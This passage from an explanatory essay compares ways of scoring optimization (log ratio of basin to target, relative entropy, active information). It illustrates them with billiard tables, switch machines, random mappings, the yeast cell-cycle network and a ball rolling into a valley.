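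Yudkowsky replied to Toby that, for a single problem, a statement of the goal may be hardly any shorter than a statement of the output, so he finds it more natural to speak of optimization across several problems. Altair's draft similarly offers a second test, checking whether the process still pursues the same target in other environments. Altair has also praised Flint's framework for covering every possible trajectory, so there is no need to identify the optimizer and imagine the world without it.

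### Billiard balls at rest

A basin doesn't determine which target to use. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint concludes that a billiard table is not an optimizing system because a nudge changes the final layout. This assumes that the target is one particular layout. A reader suggested a different target, the set of all states in which every ball is stationary. The balls reach that set from almost any start, even if someone moves one of them along the way. Flint agreed that the table is an optimizing system in this sense, as is a ball rolling down a hill.

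The table is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as an optimizing system depends on the target as well as on the table. We can roughly estimate what the choice of target changes. For sixteen balls on a table without pockets, 254 centimeters by 127, it takes about 240 bits to specify the positions to the nearest centimeter, ignoring the fact that balls can't overlap. If each ball can move at up to 5 meters per second either way along each side of the table, it takes about 319 bits to specify the velocities to the nearest centimeter per second.

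| Target | Bits by rarity alone | Share of starts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| At rest in one particular layout | 559 | 1 in 2²⁴⁰, on average |
| At rest in any layout | 319 | All |

Naming the layout as the target afterwards adds 240 bits if we measure only how rare the target is. But the starting states are divided among about 2²⁴⁰ layouts, so the average basin shrinks by the same factor as the target and the extra bits cancel. The remaining 319 bits come from friction, which stops the balls wherever they happen to be.

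Under the basin requirement, an observer therefore gains nothing by naming the exact layout, but can still watch the table and then choose "at rest" as the target. The reader who suggested that target also gave the example of a knife that nobody sharpens. It becomes dull from a wide range of starting conditions, so dullness also meets the basin requirement.

### The minimal property

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar describe how to get the target from the system's behavior. They hold the pattern and the set of contexts fixed and look for the *minimal property*, the smallest set of boards that the pattern reaches from all of those contexts.

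Their two main examples are a still life, which is a pattern that never changes, and an eater. Suppose we place a still life on 1,000 different boards that contain other still lifes, none of them touching it. Nothing moves, so the 1,000 boards end in 1,000 different states, and the minimal property contains all of them. If we instead place an eater on 1,000 boards where gliders are heading toward it on paths it can handle, every board ends with the eater alone, so the minimal property contains a single board. The ratio of starting boards to final boards is 1,000 to 1 for the eater, or about 10 bits, and 1 to 1 for the still life.

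If all starts are allowed on the billiard table, the same procedure gives the target that the reader proposed, the set of all layouts at rest. Some starts have every ball already at rest, and those never change, so the minimal property must include every layout at rest, and a single layout is too small. The property needs nothing else, because friction brings all the other starts into that set.

The result still depends on which starts the observer includes. With only one start, a target of one board is always enough, and the observer is again naming the outcome afterwards. The result also depends on what "smallest" means. Krakovna and Kumar count boards in their examples, but they also consider measuring a property by its Kolmogorov complexity. The 1,000 unchanged boards are a small set, but describing them may take a very long list. "Any still life" has a short description and covers infinitely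 many boards, including all 1,000. It is therefore the larger target by count but may be the smaller one by complexity, and Krakovna and Kumar don't settle which measure to use.

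## How do bits of optimization combine the two sizes?

The eater's score of about 10 bits came from dividing 1,000 starting boards by one final board. That score is an example of the log ratio, which in terms of the reference measure μ is

log ratio = log₂( μ(B) / μ(T) ).

Each extra bit doubles the number of starting states that end up, on average, at each target state. To see how the log ratio relates to Yudkowsky's measure, divide both sizes by the size of the whole space, μ(S). The score then splits into two parts:

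log ratio = −log₂( μ(T)/μ(S) ) + log₂( μ(B)/μ(S) ).

The *target term*, −log₂(μ(T)/μ(S)), grows as the target shrinks. If the target contains every state at least as good as some outcome, this term is Yudkowsky's score for that outcome. The *basin term*, log₂(μ(B)/μ(S)), is the logarithm of the basin fraction, which can't exceed 1, so this term never adds to the score. Each halving of the basin subtracts one bit from the score. When the basin is the whole space, the basin term is zero and the log ratio equals Yudkowsky's measure.

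The log ratio distinguishes the three square-root programs, which neither size could do alone. On the interval from −1,000 to 1,000, the original program has a target term of 40.5 bits and a basin term of −6.5, so it scores about 34 bits. The program with the sloppy stopping rule scores 14, and the one with shorter steps scores 37.

The size of the whole space cancels out of the ratio. If we shrink the interval to run from −22.4 to 22.4, the original program's target term falls to about 35 bits and its basin term rises to −1, but the score is still 34. Padding the state space with outcomes that never lead to the target raises Yudkowsky's score but not the log ratio. The choice of reference measure still matters, because it determines the weight of each state in the basin and the target.

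A capped bottle scores zero, because its basin and target are the same set. The score is negative if the target is larger than the set of starts that lead to it.

### Three machines with ten switches

Ten switches, each on or off, have 1,024 possible settings. Suppose we count each setting equally and compare three machines:

- The *one-switch machine* turns on switch 1 and leaves the others alone. Its target is the 512 settings with switch 1 on.
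- The *six-switch machine* turns on switches 1 to 6 and leaves the others alone. Its target is the 16 settings with those six on.
- The *ten-switch machine* turns on all ten, but it only works if switches 1 to 4 are already on. Otherwise it does nothing. Its target is a single setting, and 64 starts lead there.

| Machine | Basin | Target | Target term | Basin term | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
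| One-switch | 1,024 | 512 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Six-switch | 1,024 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ten-switch | 64 | 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |

The one-switch machine has the lowest score even though it works from every start, which gives it the widest possible basin. The other two tie because each sets six switches that could have started in any position. The ten-switch machine finishes with ten switches on, but four of them had to be on at the start.

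The tied machines behave differently. From a random start, the ten-switch machine does nothing 15 times out of 16, while the six-switch machine always turns on its six switches. For someone who needs all ten on, the machines are equally good, because the six-switch machine also succeeds one time in 16, when the last four switches happen to be on. Someone who needs only the first six on is better off with the six-switch machine, which always succeeds, while the ten-switch machine still succeeds only one time in 16. The ten-switch machine scores only 2 bits for that target, so the tie in the table depends on scoring each machine against its own target.

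### What unreliability costs

Suppose a random draw hits a target with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A system that reaches the target from every starting state scores 20 bits, and one that reaches it from half of them scores 19, only one bit less.

We can see why by counting attempts. Random draws take about 1,048,576 attempts on average to hit the target, the half-reliable system takes two, and the perfect one takes one. The log ratio is the logarithm of the factor by which a system cuts the number of attempts, and needing two attempts instead of one only halves that factor. The log ratio is a reasonable measure when failures do little harm, as in guessing a password, but a poor way to compare two systems for landing aircraft.

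*Relative entropy* takes failures into account. Let q be the system's success rate and p the default probability of success. A success is q/p times as likely with the system as without it, so it provides log₂(q/p) bits of evidence that the system is at work. A failure is (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as likely, which is evidence against the system if q is greater than p. Relative entropy is the average evidence per run:

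D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The half-reliable system scores 19 bits for each success and −1 bit for each failure, so it averages 9 bits. The perfect system never fails, so it averages 20 bits.

*Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories* (2014) explains that the probability that N independent draws from one distribution could have come from another shrinks roughly as e^(−ND), where D is the relative entropy, or as 2^(−ND) with D in bits. For ten runs of the half-reliable system, this estimate is 2⁻⁹⁰. The exact probability of getting five or more successes in ten runs by chance is about 2⁻⁹².

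*Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead handles unreliability by averaging Yudkowsky's score over an action's possible outcomes. If all hits rank equally and all misses rank equally below them, a hit scores 20 bits here and a miss scores zero.

| Success rate | Log ratio | Average Yudkowsky score | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 18 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 10 | 9 |
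| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The log ratio can mislead, most clearly in the last row, where a system that fails 1,023 times out of 1,024 still gets half the score of one that never fails.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a version of relative entropy based on the ranking of outcomes. For a target that a system either hits or misses, this version equals q log₂(q/p), the success rate multiplied by the log ratio, and leaves out the term for failures. The half-reliable system scores 9.5 bits.

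### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, call the logarithm of q/p *active information*. They define it as *endogenous information*, −log₂ p, minus *exogenous information*, −log₂ q. Endogenous information is the difficulty of hitting the target by random search, and exogenous information is the difficulty that remains once the search uses knowledge about the problem. If q is the basin fraction and p is the target's share of the space, the endogenous information is the target term and the exogenous information is the basin term with its sign reversed.

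One example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of endogenous information. Someone who is correctly told that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The difference, 5 bits, is the active information, one bit for each wheel. If the tip is wrong and every digit is odd, the guesses cannot succeed, and the active information is minus infinity.

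Unlike active information, relative entropy is never negative, even for a system that does worse than chance. Dembski and Marks consider a target that is one of eight equally likely outcomes. Doubling the chance of hitting it gives 1 bit of active information, and halving the chance gives −1 bit. The relative entropies are 0.08 and 0.03 bits, so anyone who uses relative entropy also has to say whether the system beats chance.

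The term "active information" comes from the intelligent-design movement, which holds that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than unguided evolution does. In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Tellgren (2007) criticized an early draft of Dembski and Marks's article, pointing out that its new kinds of information were logarithms of ordinary probabilities. When the article appeared, Dembski announced it as a "pro-ID" paper on the blog Uncommon Descent, in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). The follow-up, *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010), lists Dembski's affiliation as the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design.

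Dembski and Marks attribute active information to the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. The formula doesn't establish where the advantage came from. The billiard table in the last section scores 319 bits for bringing every ball to rest, but friction does this without using anyone's knowledge of the target, so one can use the formula without accepting the argument for design.

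Brute force also raises the score under this formula. Dembski and Marks show that if Q random guesses count as one search, the active information is about log₂ Q, as long as the chance of success remains small. A search that makes 1,024 random guesses therefore gets about 10 bits, only one more than a search that makes 512. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's measure, which includes neither the number of trials nor how many had to happen one after another. Dembski and Marks also define an average per query, the endogenous information divided by the number of queries needed to extract all of it.

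*The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives active information a geometric meaning. A search with b bits of active information does as well as random sampling from a space 2ᵇ times smaller. The paper also proves that at most 2⁻ᵇ of all possible search strategies gain b bits or more on a given problem. A strategy is a way of distributing probability over the possible answers. Averaged over all strategies, the chance of success is p, the same as for random sampling, because no answer is favored over any other. If more than one strategy in 1,024 succeeded at least 1,024 times as often as random sampling, those strategies alone would push the average above p. But physical processes are not random picks from the set of all strategies, so this doesn't tell us how often strong optimizers occur in nature.

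Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, later developed ways to estimate active information and to test from repeated runs whether an algorithm reaches its target more often than a default process would. The default can be uniform, or it can be the long-run distribution of a process that uses no outside information, such as evolution without selection for the target. They show that when an observer learns only that the system hit its target, active information is the log likelihood ratio between the algorithm and the default process as explanations. This explains why failures lower the log ratio so little. The ratio measures the evidence from a hit, while relative entropy averages over hits and misses.

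A parameter θ can also represent how strongly a search favors good outcomes. A function f gives each outcome x a score. The model multiplies the default probability of each outcome by e^(θf(x)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At θ = 0, the search is the default process. As θ increases, the active information rises from zero toward the endogenous information and never exceeds it.

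If f is 1 inside the target and 0 outside, the search multiplies the odds of success by e^θ. For the one-in-a-million target, θ must be about 13.9 for a success rate of 50 percent and about 20.8 for a rate of 99.9 percent. Over the same range, the log ratio rises only from 19 to just under 20 bits. In this model, θ is much better than the log ratio at distinguishing a system that often fails from one that rarely does.

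### Relative optimization

All of these scores describe how a system behaves across many starts, while Altair's *relative optimization*, from *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, is the number of bits gained in a single run. It is positive if the state moves up the ranking, negative if it moves down, and zero if its rank doesn't change. If the probability distribution stays the same throughout the run, the values for successive stages add up to the value for the whole run. Altair compares this to voltage, where only the difference between two points has a physical meaning.

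Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states, ranked from 1 (best) to 1,024 (worst). A run from rank 64 to rank 1 has a relative optimization of 6 bits. A system whose basin is the top 64 states and whose target is the best one also has a log ratio of 6 bits. The log ratio equals the relative optimization of a run from the worst state in the basin. Runs from better starting states gain less, so the average over all 64 starts is about 4.6 bits.

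The log ratio can also be smaller than relative optimization. If the basin consists of the best state and the 63 worst, the log ratio is still 6 bits, but nearly every run gains between 9.9 and 10 bits. This happens because the log ratio depends on how many starts lead to the target, not on how far up the ranking each one moves, which is what relative optimization measures.

A single run can also score well by luck. The machine that turns over every second coin takes each start to a different final row, so the final rows are the same set as the starting rows. Under any ranking, the gains and losses over all 1,048,576 starts therefore add up to zero. One run may gain 20 bits, but the machine has no overall tendency to move up the ranking.

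### Near misses and degrees of success

The log ratio keeps the all-or-nothing target that Kosoy pointed out in Flint's definition, whereas work on agents usually uses a utility function, which allows for degrees of success. With the same 1,024 ranked states and the top 16 as the target, a system that always ends at rank 1 and a system whose runs are spread evenly over the top 16 both score 6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the first system 10 bits and the second an average of about 7.2.

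If every run narrowly misses the target by ending at rank 17, the system's basin is empty and its log ratio is minus infinity. Yudkowsky's measure still gives each of those runs about 5.9 bits.

One remedy is to vary the cutoff. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer define the target as all states whose value of f is at or above a threshold, so one can raise the threshold in steps and record the share of starts that succeed each time:

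| Target | Target term | Always rank 1 | Spread over top 16 | Always rank 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 32 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 16 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top 8 | 7 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Top 4 | 8 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Top 1 | 10 | 100% | 6.25% | 0% |

The evenly spread system has a log ratio of 6 bits in every row from the top 16 down, because its success rate halves each time the target does. The always-best system gains one bit each time the target halves. The table also shows the near miss, since the system that ends at rank 17 always succeeds when the target is the top 32.

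Varying the cutoff recovers the order of the states but not how much better one state is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking without a measure of how good each state is appears to be quite limiting. The state ranked 17th might be almost as good as the state ranked first, or it might be a disaster, and the ranking would be the same.

Measuring optimization with a utility function is difficult. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring every utility from the worst outcome upward. This meets the requirement, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, so one could change it by adding a terrible outcome with zero probability. The post ends without a satisfactory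 formula.

### One number or two

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar describe two axes, the range of contexts and the restrictiveness of the target, but don't combine them into a score. Besides counting boards or using program length, they suggest measuring a target by the average number of live cells on its boards or the average area of the smallest rectangle around those cells. They found no clearly correct choice.

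Harris, a reader, suggested expressing size as the logarithm of the number of states. If we do this for both the basin and the target, subtracting one logarithm from the other gives the log of their ratio. But the Game of Life has an infinite board, so the basin and the target may both contain infinitely many states, and their ratio is then undefined without a measure over states. The subtraction also makes no sense if one size is a number of boards and the other is a program length.

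Some comparisons don't require a combined score. If one system has a basin at least as large as another's and a target at least as small, with the same state space and measure, it is at least as strong by either size. The square-root program with shorter steps beats the original in this way, and the original beats the sloppy one. The six-switch machine likewise beats the one-switch machine. The ten-switch machine has a smaller target than the six-switch machine but also a smaller basin, so ranking those two requires a rule for trading one size against the other. The log ratio is one such rule, under which halving the target exactly offsets halving the basin.

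Under that exchange rate, adding parts to a system can raise its score while making it less reliable. Suppose a device has ten independent parts, and each one reaches a target covering 1/32 of its own states from 90 percent of its starts. Each part has a log ratio of 4.8 bits. Basin fractions and target shares both multiply across independent parts, so the log ratios add up and the whole device scores about 48 bits. But all ten parts reach their targets in only 35 percent of runs.

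The basin fraction and the target's share are more useful together than the log ratio alone, because they determine the log ratio but can't be recovered from it. They also determine the relative entropy if the target's share is the default probability of success. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* similarly lists strength, robustness and the target as separate things to calculate, and Altair's draft leaves robustness to a separate measure.

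A single number is still convenient for ranking many systems, provided that failures do little harm and everyone uses the same target and measure. In other cases, reporting the two terms separately can change the decision. The device with ten parts has a basin fraction of 35 percent and a target term of 50 bits. A buyer who needs it to work nine times out of ten can reject it because of the basin fraction, but could not see the problem from the combined score of 48 bits.

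## How high do systems that nobody designed score?

In the last section, we scored machines that people built to reach their targets. A high score is evidence of design or selection only if systems that were neither designed nor selected rarely score as high, so we need to know how high such systems score by chance.

### A thousand states with random successors

A *random map* is about the simplest system that nobody designed. It assigns each of n states a successor drawn at random from all n, including the state itself. The successors stay fixed, so every trajectory eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same cycle forever. The cycle may be a single state.

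Random maps merge trajectories without having a target. In a map of 1,000 states, about 368 have no predecessor, because the probability that all 1,000 random draws of a successor miss a given state is about 1/e. If trajectories start from every state at once, they occupy about 632 states after one step, about 470 after two, and eventually only the states on cycles.

To estimate how many such states there are, follow the trajectory from one state. That state lies on a cycle of length k if the first k states on the trajectory are all different and the next step leads back to the start. The chance that the first k are different is the same as in the birthday problem:

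(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n) ⋯ (1 − (k−1)/n) ≈ e^(−k²/2n).

The chance that the next step leads back to the start is 1/n. Summing over the n possible starts cancels the 1/n, so the expected number of states on cycles is the sum of e^(−k²/2n) over all k. This sum is close to the area under half of a bell curve, √(πn/2).

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 39.6 states. If we take all of them as the target and the whole space as the basin, the log ratio is log₂(1,000/39.6), or about 4.7 bits.

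Individual maps vary around this figure. Finch (2022) explains in *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* that the number of states on cycles, divided by √n, approaches a Rayleigh distribution as n grows. For 1,000 states, about 90 percent of random maps therefore have between 10 and 77 states on cycles and score between 3.7 and 6.6 bits.

The last section's ten-switch machine that turns on six switches scored 6 bits, but about one in eight random maps of the same size scores at least as high. The machine that turns on one switch scored 1 bit, which is lower than almost any random map of that size. A low score doesn't rule out design, since somebody may have wanted only one switch turned on.

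The number of final states grows only as the square root of n, so a random map's score is about half of log₂ n, minus a third of a bit:

| States | Expected final states | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.7 |
| 2,048 (11 switches) | 57 | 5.2 |
| 1 million | 1,253 | 9.6 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (100 switches) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 49.7 |

All of these bits come from merging. If no two states share a successor, every state lies on a cycle and the score is zero however large the system is, as with the machine that turns over every second coin.

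### Why one basin dominates

A random map usually has only a few basins, and one of them is usually much larger than the rest. Finch gives the expected number of basins in a map on n states as roughly half the natural logarithm of n. The more exact figure is about four for 1,000 states and between seven and eight for a million.

We can see why one basin dominates by following two trajectories from random starts, one after the other. The second trajectory runs until it reaches a state that either trajectory has already visited, and it is equally likely to reach any of those states. On average, two thirds of them lie on the first trajectory, so the second ends up in the same basin as the first about two times in three. The chance that two random starts share a basin can't exceed the largest basin's share of the space, so the largest basin must hold at least two thirds of the states on average.

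The exact average is higher, at 0.7578 for large n. Mutafchiev and Finch (2025) report this value in *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings* and credit Philippe Flajolet and Andrew Odlyzko with deriving it. In a map of 1,000 states, the largest basin therefore holds about 758 states on average.

Finch also gives the distribution of the largest basin's share. For any a between one half and one, the probability that the share exceeds a is

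½ ln( (1 + √(1−a)) / (1 − √(1−a)) ).

By this formula, 88 percent of large random maps have a basin that covers more than half the space, and 23 percent have one that covers more than 95 percent. Someone who didn't know this would take a basin fraction of 95 percent as a sign of careful engineering.

The cycle at the bottom of the largest basin is small. Mutafchiev and Finch (2023) calculate in *On the Deepest Cycle of a Random Mapping* that its average length is about 0.6884√n, which is 22 states when n is 1,000. An observer who picks the largest basin and uses its cycle as the target gets a log ratio of about log₂(758/22), or 5.1 bits.

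This calculation uses Milnor's definition of a basin, which requires a trajectory to enter the target and stay there. If passing through the target once were enough, the observer could choose any single state on the largest cycle as the target, because every trajectory in that cycle's basin eventually visits it. That one-state target would have a basin of 758 states, and an ordinary random map would score 9.6 bits out of a possible 10.

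### The yeast cell cycle

*The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2004) applies the same kind of analysis to the proteins that control how budding yeast grows and divides. Its model is a simplified network of 11 nodes, each a protein or a small group of related proteins that is either on or off, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Arrows between the nodes represent activation (+1) or inhibition (−1). At each step, a node adds up the arrows from all the nodes that are on. It turns on if the total is positive and off if the total is negative. If the total is zero, it stays as it was, except that a node that no other node inhibits switches itself off when it receives no input.

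Li and colleagues ran the model from all 2,048 states, and every run ended in one of seven fixed points. The basins contain 1,764, 151, 109, 9, 7, 7 and 1 states. The largest, with 86 percent of the states, belongs to the resting state called G1, where a cell waits until it is large enough to divide. If a signal that the cell is large enough turns on one more node, the network goes through twelve steps that match the phases of cell division and returns to G1.

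With one target state and 1,764 starting states, the log ratio is log₂ 1,764, or 10.8 bits. A system with 2,048 states can score at most 11 bits.

About 39 percent of large random maps have a basin that covers at least 86 percent of the space, so the size of the network's basin is unremarkable. But a basin of that size rarely ends in a single state. By a formula that Mutafchiev and Finch give for maps with only one basin, the chance is about 1.8 percent at this size. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.7 percent, so about one random map in 140 would match the network's score.

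But a random map is a poor comparison for this network, because the network's rules make fixed points more likely. A node with no net input usually stays as it was. If every node is off, no node receives any input, so the all-off state is a fixed point however the network is wired. A single-state target is therefore much less surprising here than in a random map.

Li and colleagues made a closer comparison between the yeast network, which evolution has shaped, and 10,000 random networks with the same number of nodes and the same number of arrows of each type. The random networks had 14.28 attractors on average, twice as many as the yeast network, but 10.34 percent of them still had a basin of at least 1,764 states. The share that matches the yeast network's log ratio may be somewhat lower, because some of these basins may end in cycles, and a cycle of two or more states can't score above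 10 bits in a space of this size.

The routes to the resting state were more unusual. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 2,048 trajectories use each step from one state to another, then averaged these counts along each trajectory and over all starting states. The yeast network scored 743. The random networks averaged 124, and only 0.25 percent of them reached 743. From most starting states, the yeast network soon joins the sequence of cell division and follows it to the end. The log ratio doesn't measure this, because it would be the same if all 1,764 states jumped to the resting state in one step.

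Deleting, adding or reversing a single arrow in the network's wiring usually changed the size of the largest basin only slightly. The random networks were just as stable in this respect, so this stability is not necessarily a sign of careful design.

### Networks that do the same job

Evolution might have selected the yeast network for its large basin, or only for its ability to run the cell cycle, with the basin as a side effect. Lau, Ganguli and Tang, in *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics*, tested this by comparing the yeast network with others that perform the same sequence of steps. (Tang had also worked on the original study.)

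A node's next state depends only on the arrows that point to it, so they could treat each node separately. For each node, they checked all 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations of incoming arrows and kept those that switch the node correctly throughout the cycle. Choosing any one of the surviving combinations for each node gives a network that runs the cell cycle. Of the 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ possible networks, 5.11 × 10³⁴ do so. The functional information of the ability to run the cell cycle is therefore about 76 bits, far more than the 10.8 bits of the resting state's log ratio.

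Lau and colleagues then drew 1,000 working networks with 34 arrows, the same number as in yeast, and randomly rewired each one as a control. The working networks had larger basins than the rewired ones. They reported this under the heading "Large Basins for Free" and suggested that it happens because a long sequence of states gives other trajectories many places to join.

The share of systems with a basin of at least 1,764 states varies greatly between the comparison groups:

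| Comparison group | Share with a basin this large |
|---|---|
| Random maps with as many states | 39% |
| Random networks of Li and colleagues | 10.3% |
| Networks that run the cell cycle | 7.5% |
| Rewired networks of Lau and colleagues | 0.7% |

The gap between the two sets of random networks is surprising, since both use 11 nodes and 34 arrows. Li and colleagues kept yeast's numbers of activating and inhibiting arrows. Lau and colleagues started from working networks, whose mix of arrows could differ from yeast's, and required every node to stay connected to the rest. Differences like these may explain the gap, which changes the estimated rarity of the same basin by a factor of about fifteen.

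By the table's figures, finding a basin of this size would raise the odds of selection for large basins by a factor of at most about 13 when the alternative is an ordinary network that runs the cell cycle. The factor would be lower if such selection sometimes produced smaller basins.

The converging routes were still unusual in this comparison. Only 3.1 percent of the working networks had traffic as concentrated as yeast's, and none of the rewired ones did. Lau and colleagues took this as a sign of selection for convergence beyond what the cell cycle requires. But they tested several properties, so one or two results at that level are weaker evidence than the same result from a single test planned in advance.

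Yeast did worse than average at surviving changes to its wiring. Its largest attractor survived 65.7 percent of single-arrow changes, and about 81 percent of the working networks did at least as well. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which found that only a very small fraction of changes removed the resting state. It also weakens the claim in that study's title, at least for damage to the wiring.

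Davidich and Bornholdt (2007), in *Boolean network model predicts cell cycle sequence of fission yeast*, found that the resting state is also the dominant attractor in the control network of fission yeast, although its circuitry differs markedly from that of budding yeast. Both networks have to run a long sequence that ends at rest, and the results of Lau and colleagues suggest that this alone makes a large resting basin likely. Selection could also have favored a large resting basin in both species.

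### Choosing the comparison

The right comparison for a score depends on the claim. To argue that a system reaches its target better than chance, one needs to compare it with random systems that have the same number of states and the same kind of rules, and to choose every system's target in the same way. If an observer scores the largest basin in the real system, they should also score the largest basin in each random system. To argue that selection favored the basin itself, one needs to compare the system with others that already do the same job.

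The share of comparison systems that score at least as high is more useful than the number of bits alone, which can mislead. If a system of 100 switches ends up in a final set from every starting setting, a score of 50 bits is ordinary, because a random map of that size typically scores about the same. Only about one random map in two million would score 60 bits or more, and each additional bit in this range makes such a score about four times rarer.

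Even a score that random maps almost never reach doesn't establish design or selection. The billiard table scored 319 bits because friction brings every ball to rest. A random map with as many states would score about 279 bits, and fewer than one in 10²³ would score as high as the table. The table's rules are very different from those of a randomly drawn map, but nobody designed friction and nothing selected it.

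## Why does a ball rolling into a valley still score highly?

A ball rolling into a valley scores highly because of gravity, much as the billiard table scored 319 bits because of friction. Suppose a round valley is 200 meters across, and a ball released anywhere in it rolls down and stops within 10 centimeters of the lowest point. We count only the ball's position and measure sets of positions by area. The basin is the whole valley, and the target is the circle where the ball can stop. The target's radius is a thousandth of the valley's, so its area is a millionth of the valley's, and the log ratio is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. That is more than the six-switch machine's 6 bits or the yeast network's 10.8.

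Neither basin size nor target size rules out the ball. Its basin is as large as possible, its target is tiny, and it always reaches that target, so its relative entropy is also 19.9 bits. If the valley were smooth enough for the ball to stop within a millimeter of the lowest point, the score would rise to 33.2 bits.

The score is this high because area is the reference measure. The patch covers a millionth of the area, but anyone who knows how balls roll would expect the ball to end up there, so a target can be small without being improbable. Writers on optimization have variously accepted the result, changed the default distribution, given credit only for feedback, or required more than convergence.

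### Accepting the ball as an optimizer

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint accepts the ball as an optimizing system, even though it can't withstand every change: it would stop rolling if it were reshaped into a cube. He places the ball at the weak end of a scale of robustness and a ball helped by a robot at the stronger end.

The log ratio doesn't reproduce this order by itself. In an open valley, the ball reaches the bottom from every position with or without the robot, so both systems score 19.9 bits. The robot raises the score only if the state space includes things that can stop the ball. Suppose half of all starting states contain a fence that blocks the ball, and the robot can lift the ball over it. The ball alone then reaches the bottom from half of the starting states and scores 18.9 bits, while the system with the robot still scores 19.9 (ignoring the many small faults that could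 disable the robot). Relative entropy separates them better, giving 9 bits for the ball alone and 19.9 with the robot. If obstacles stop the ball in 1,023 of every 1,024 starting states, the gap between the log ratios widens to 10 bits. The gap therefore depends on how common we assume obstacles to be.

In *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail group treats attractors as a difficult case. Most attempted definitions would count every trajectory that starts in a basin of attraction as optimizing, but most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. The group tends to accept that attractors are optimizers, although boring ones, and considers agents the more interesting class. Altair agrees. When a reader of *Draft: Introduction to optimization* suspected that a solar flare would qualify as an optimization process, Altair replied that it probably does, in the way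 that a ball rolling into a basin does. He regards agents as a special kind of optimizer and wants to understand the wider class first.

Altair distinguishes optimizers from agents in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. An optimizer only has to move the state up a ranking, but an agent also has to choose between actions with uncertain results, and a ranking isn't enough for that. Suppose the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E, and the current state is C. One action leads to B with probability 30 percent and to D with probability 70 percent, while another leads to A with probability 40 percent and to E with probability 60 percent. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. Gradient descent never involves such a choice, because it just moves downhill.

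A commenter wondered whether one could assign such values to a ball too. If the ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies might serve as something like a utility function. The commenter conceded that it would be somewhat circular to infer the values from the ball's typical behavior and then measure how well the ball optimizes for them.

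It is easier to accept that the ball is an optimizer than that the log ratio measures its strength. The ball's score of 19.9 bits is high, yet Flint calls the ball weak and Dovetail calls attractors boring. If they are right, the score leaves out something that makes an optimizer strong or interesting.

### Checkers and water running downhill

One possibility is that the ball's task is too simple, an idea Yudkowsky's readers debated in 2008. One of them compared a climber on a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If both landscapes are equally large, the climbers score the same number of bits for reaching the top, although the single hill seems much easier.

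Yudkowsky replied that the effort a task takes depends on the mind attempting it. He pointed out that researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. By his reader's reasoning, he suggested, checkers would now require no optimization power, because a program can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky himself held this absurd conclusion. One objected that a solution can be known and deterministic and still have required optimization to produce. Another asked at what point between flowing water and firing neurons a process stops being simple and deterministic. Yudkowsky then clarified that he considered the checkers program a maximally powerful optimizer for that game, though not necessarily an efficient one, and that it didn't matter that the program was deterministic.

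Determinism can't disqualify the ball if it doesn't disqualify the program. A reader suggested a different test, based on whether a system's final position is easier to predict than its route. A program that finds the shortest path through a maze passes, because people can predict where it will end up more accurately than which way it will turn at a particular junction. A stone rolling down a hill won't always pass, but a ball in a bumpy valley with a single lowest point will if the valley is rough enough. The bumps make the ball's route hard to predict, while its final position remains easy to predict, so the test would count it as an optimizer.

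### Altair's crater

The default distribution is a more promising place to look, because the 19.9 bits come from assuming that the ball is equally likely to end up anywhere in the valley. Altair's *Draft* describes a planet hidden by fog. Scientists land many simple probes all over its surface and expect each one to stay roughly where it lands. Instead, the probes roll far away and cluster together, because the ground is covered in huge craters.

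Altair notes that this isn't surprising to someone who already knows about the craters. It is surprising only when compared with the other landscapes that the probes might have landed on. We can see the effect by scoring the same roll against three defaults:

| What the observer assumes | Default chance of ending in the patch | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, with every landing position equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
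| A 1 percent chance that the ground slopes down to this patch, and otherwise flat ground | About 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| A valley that slopes down to this patch | Nearly 1 | 0 |

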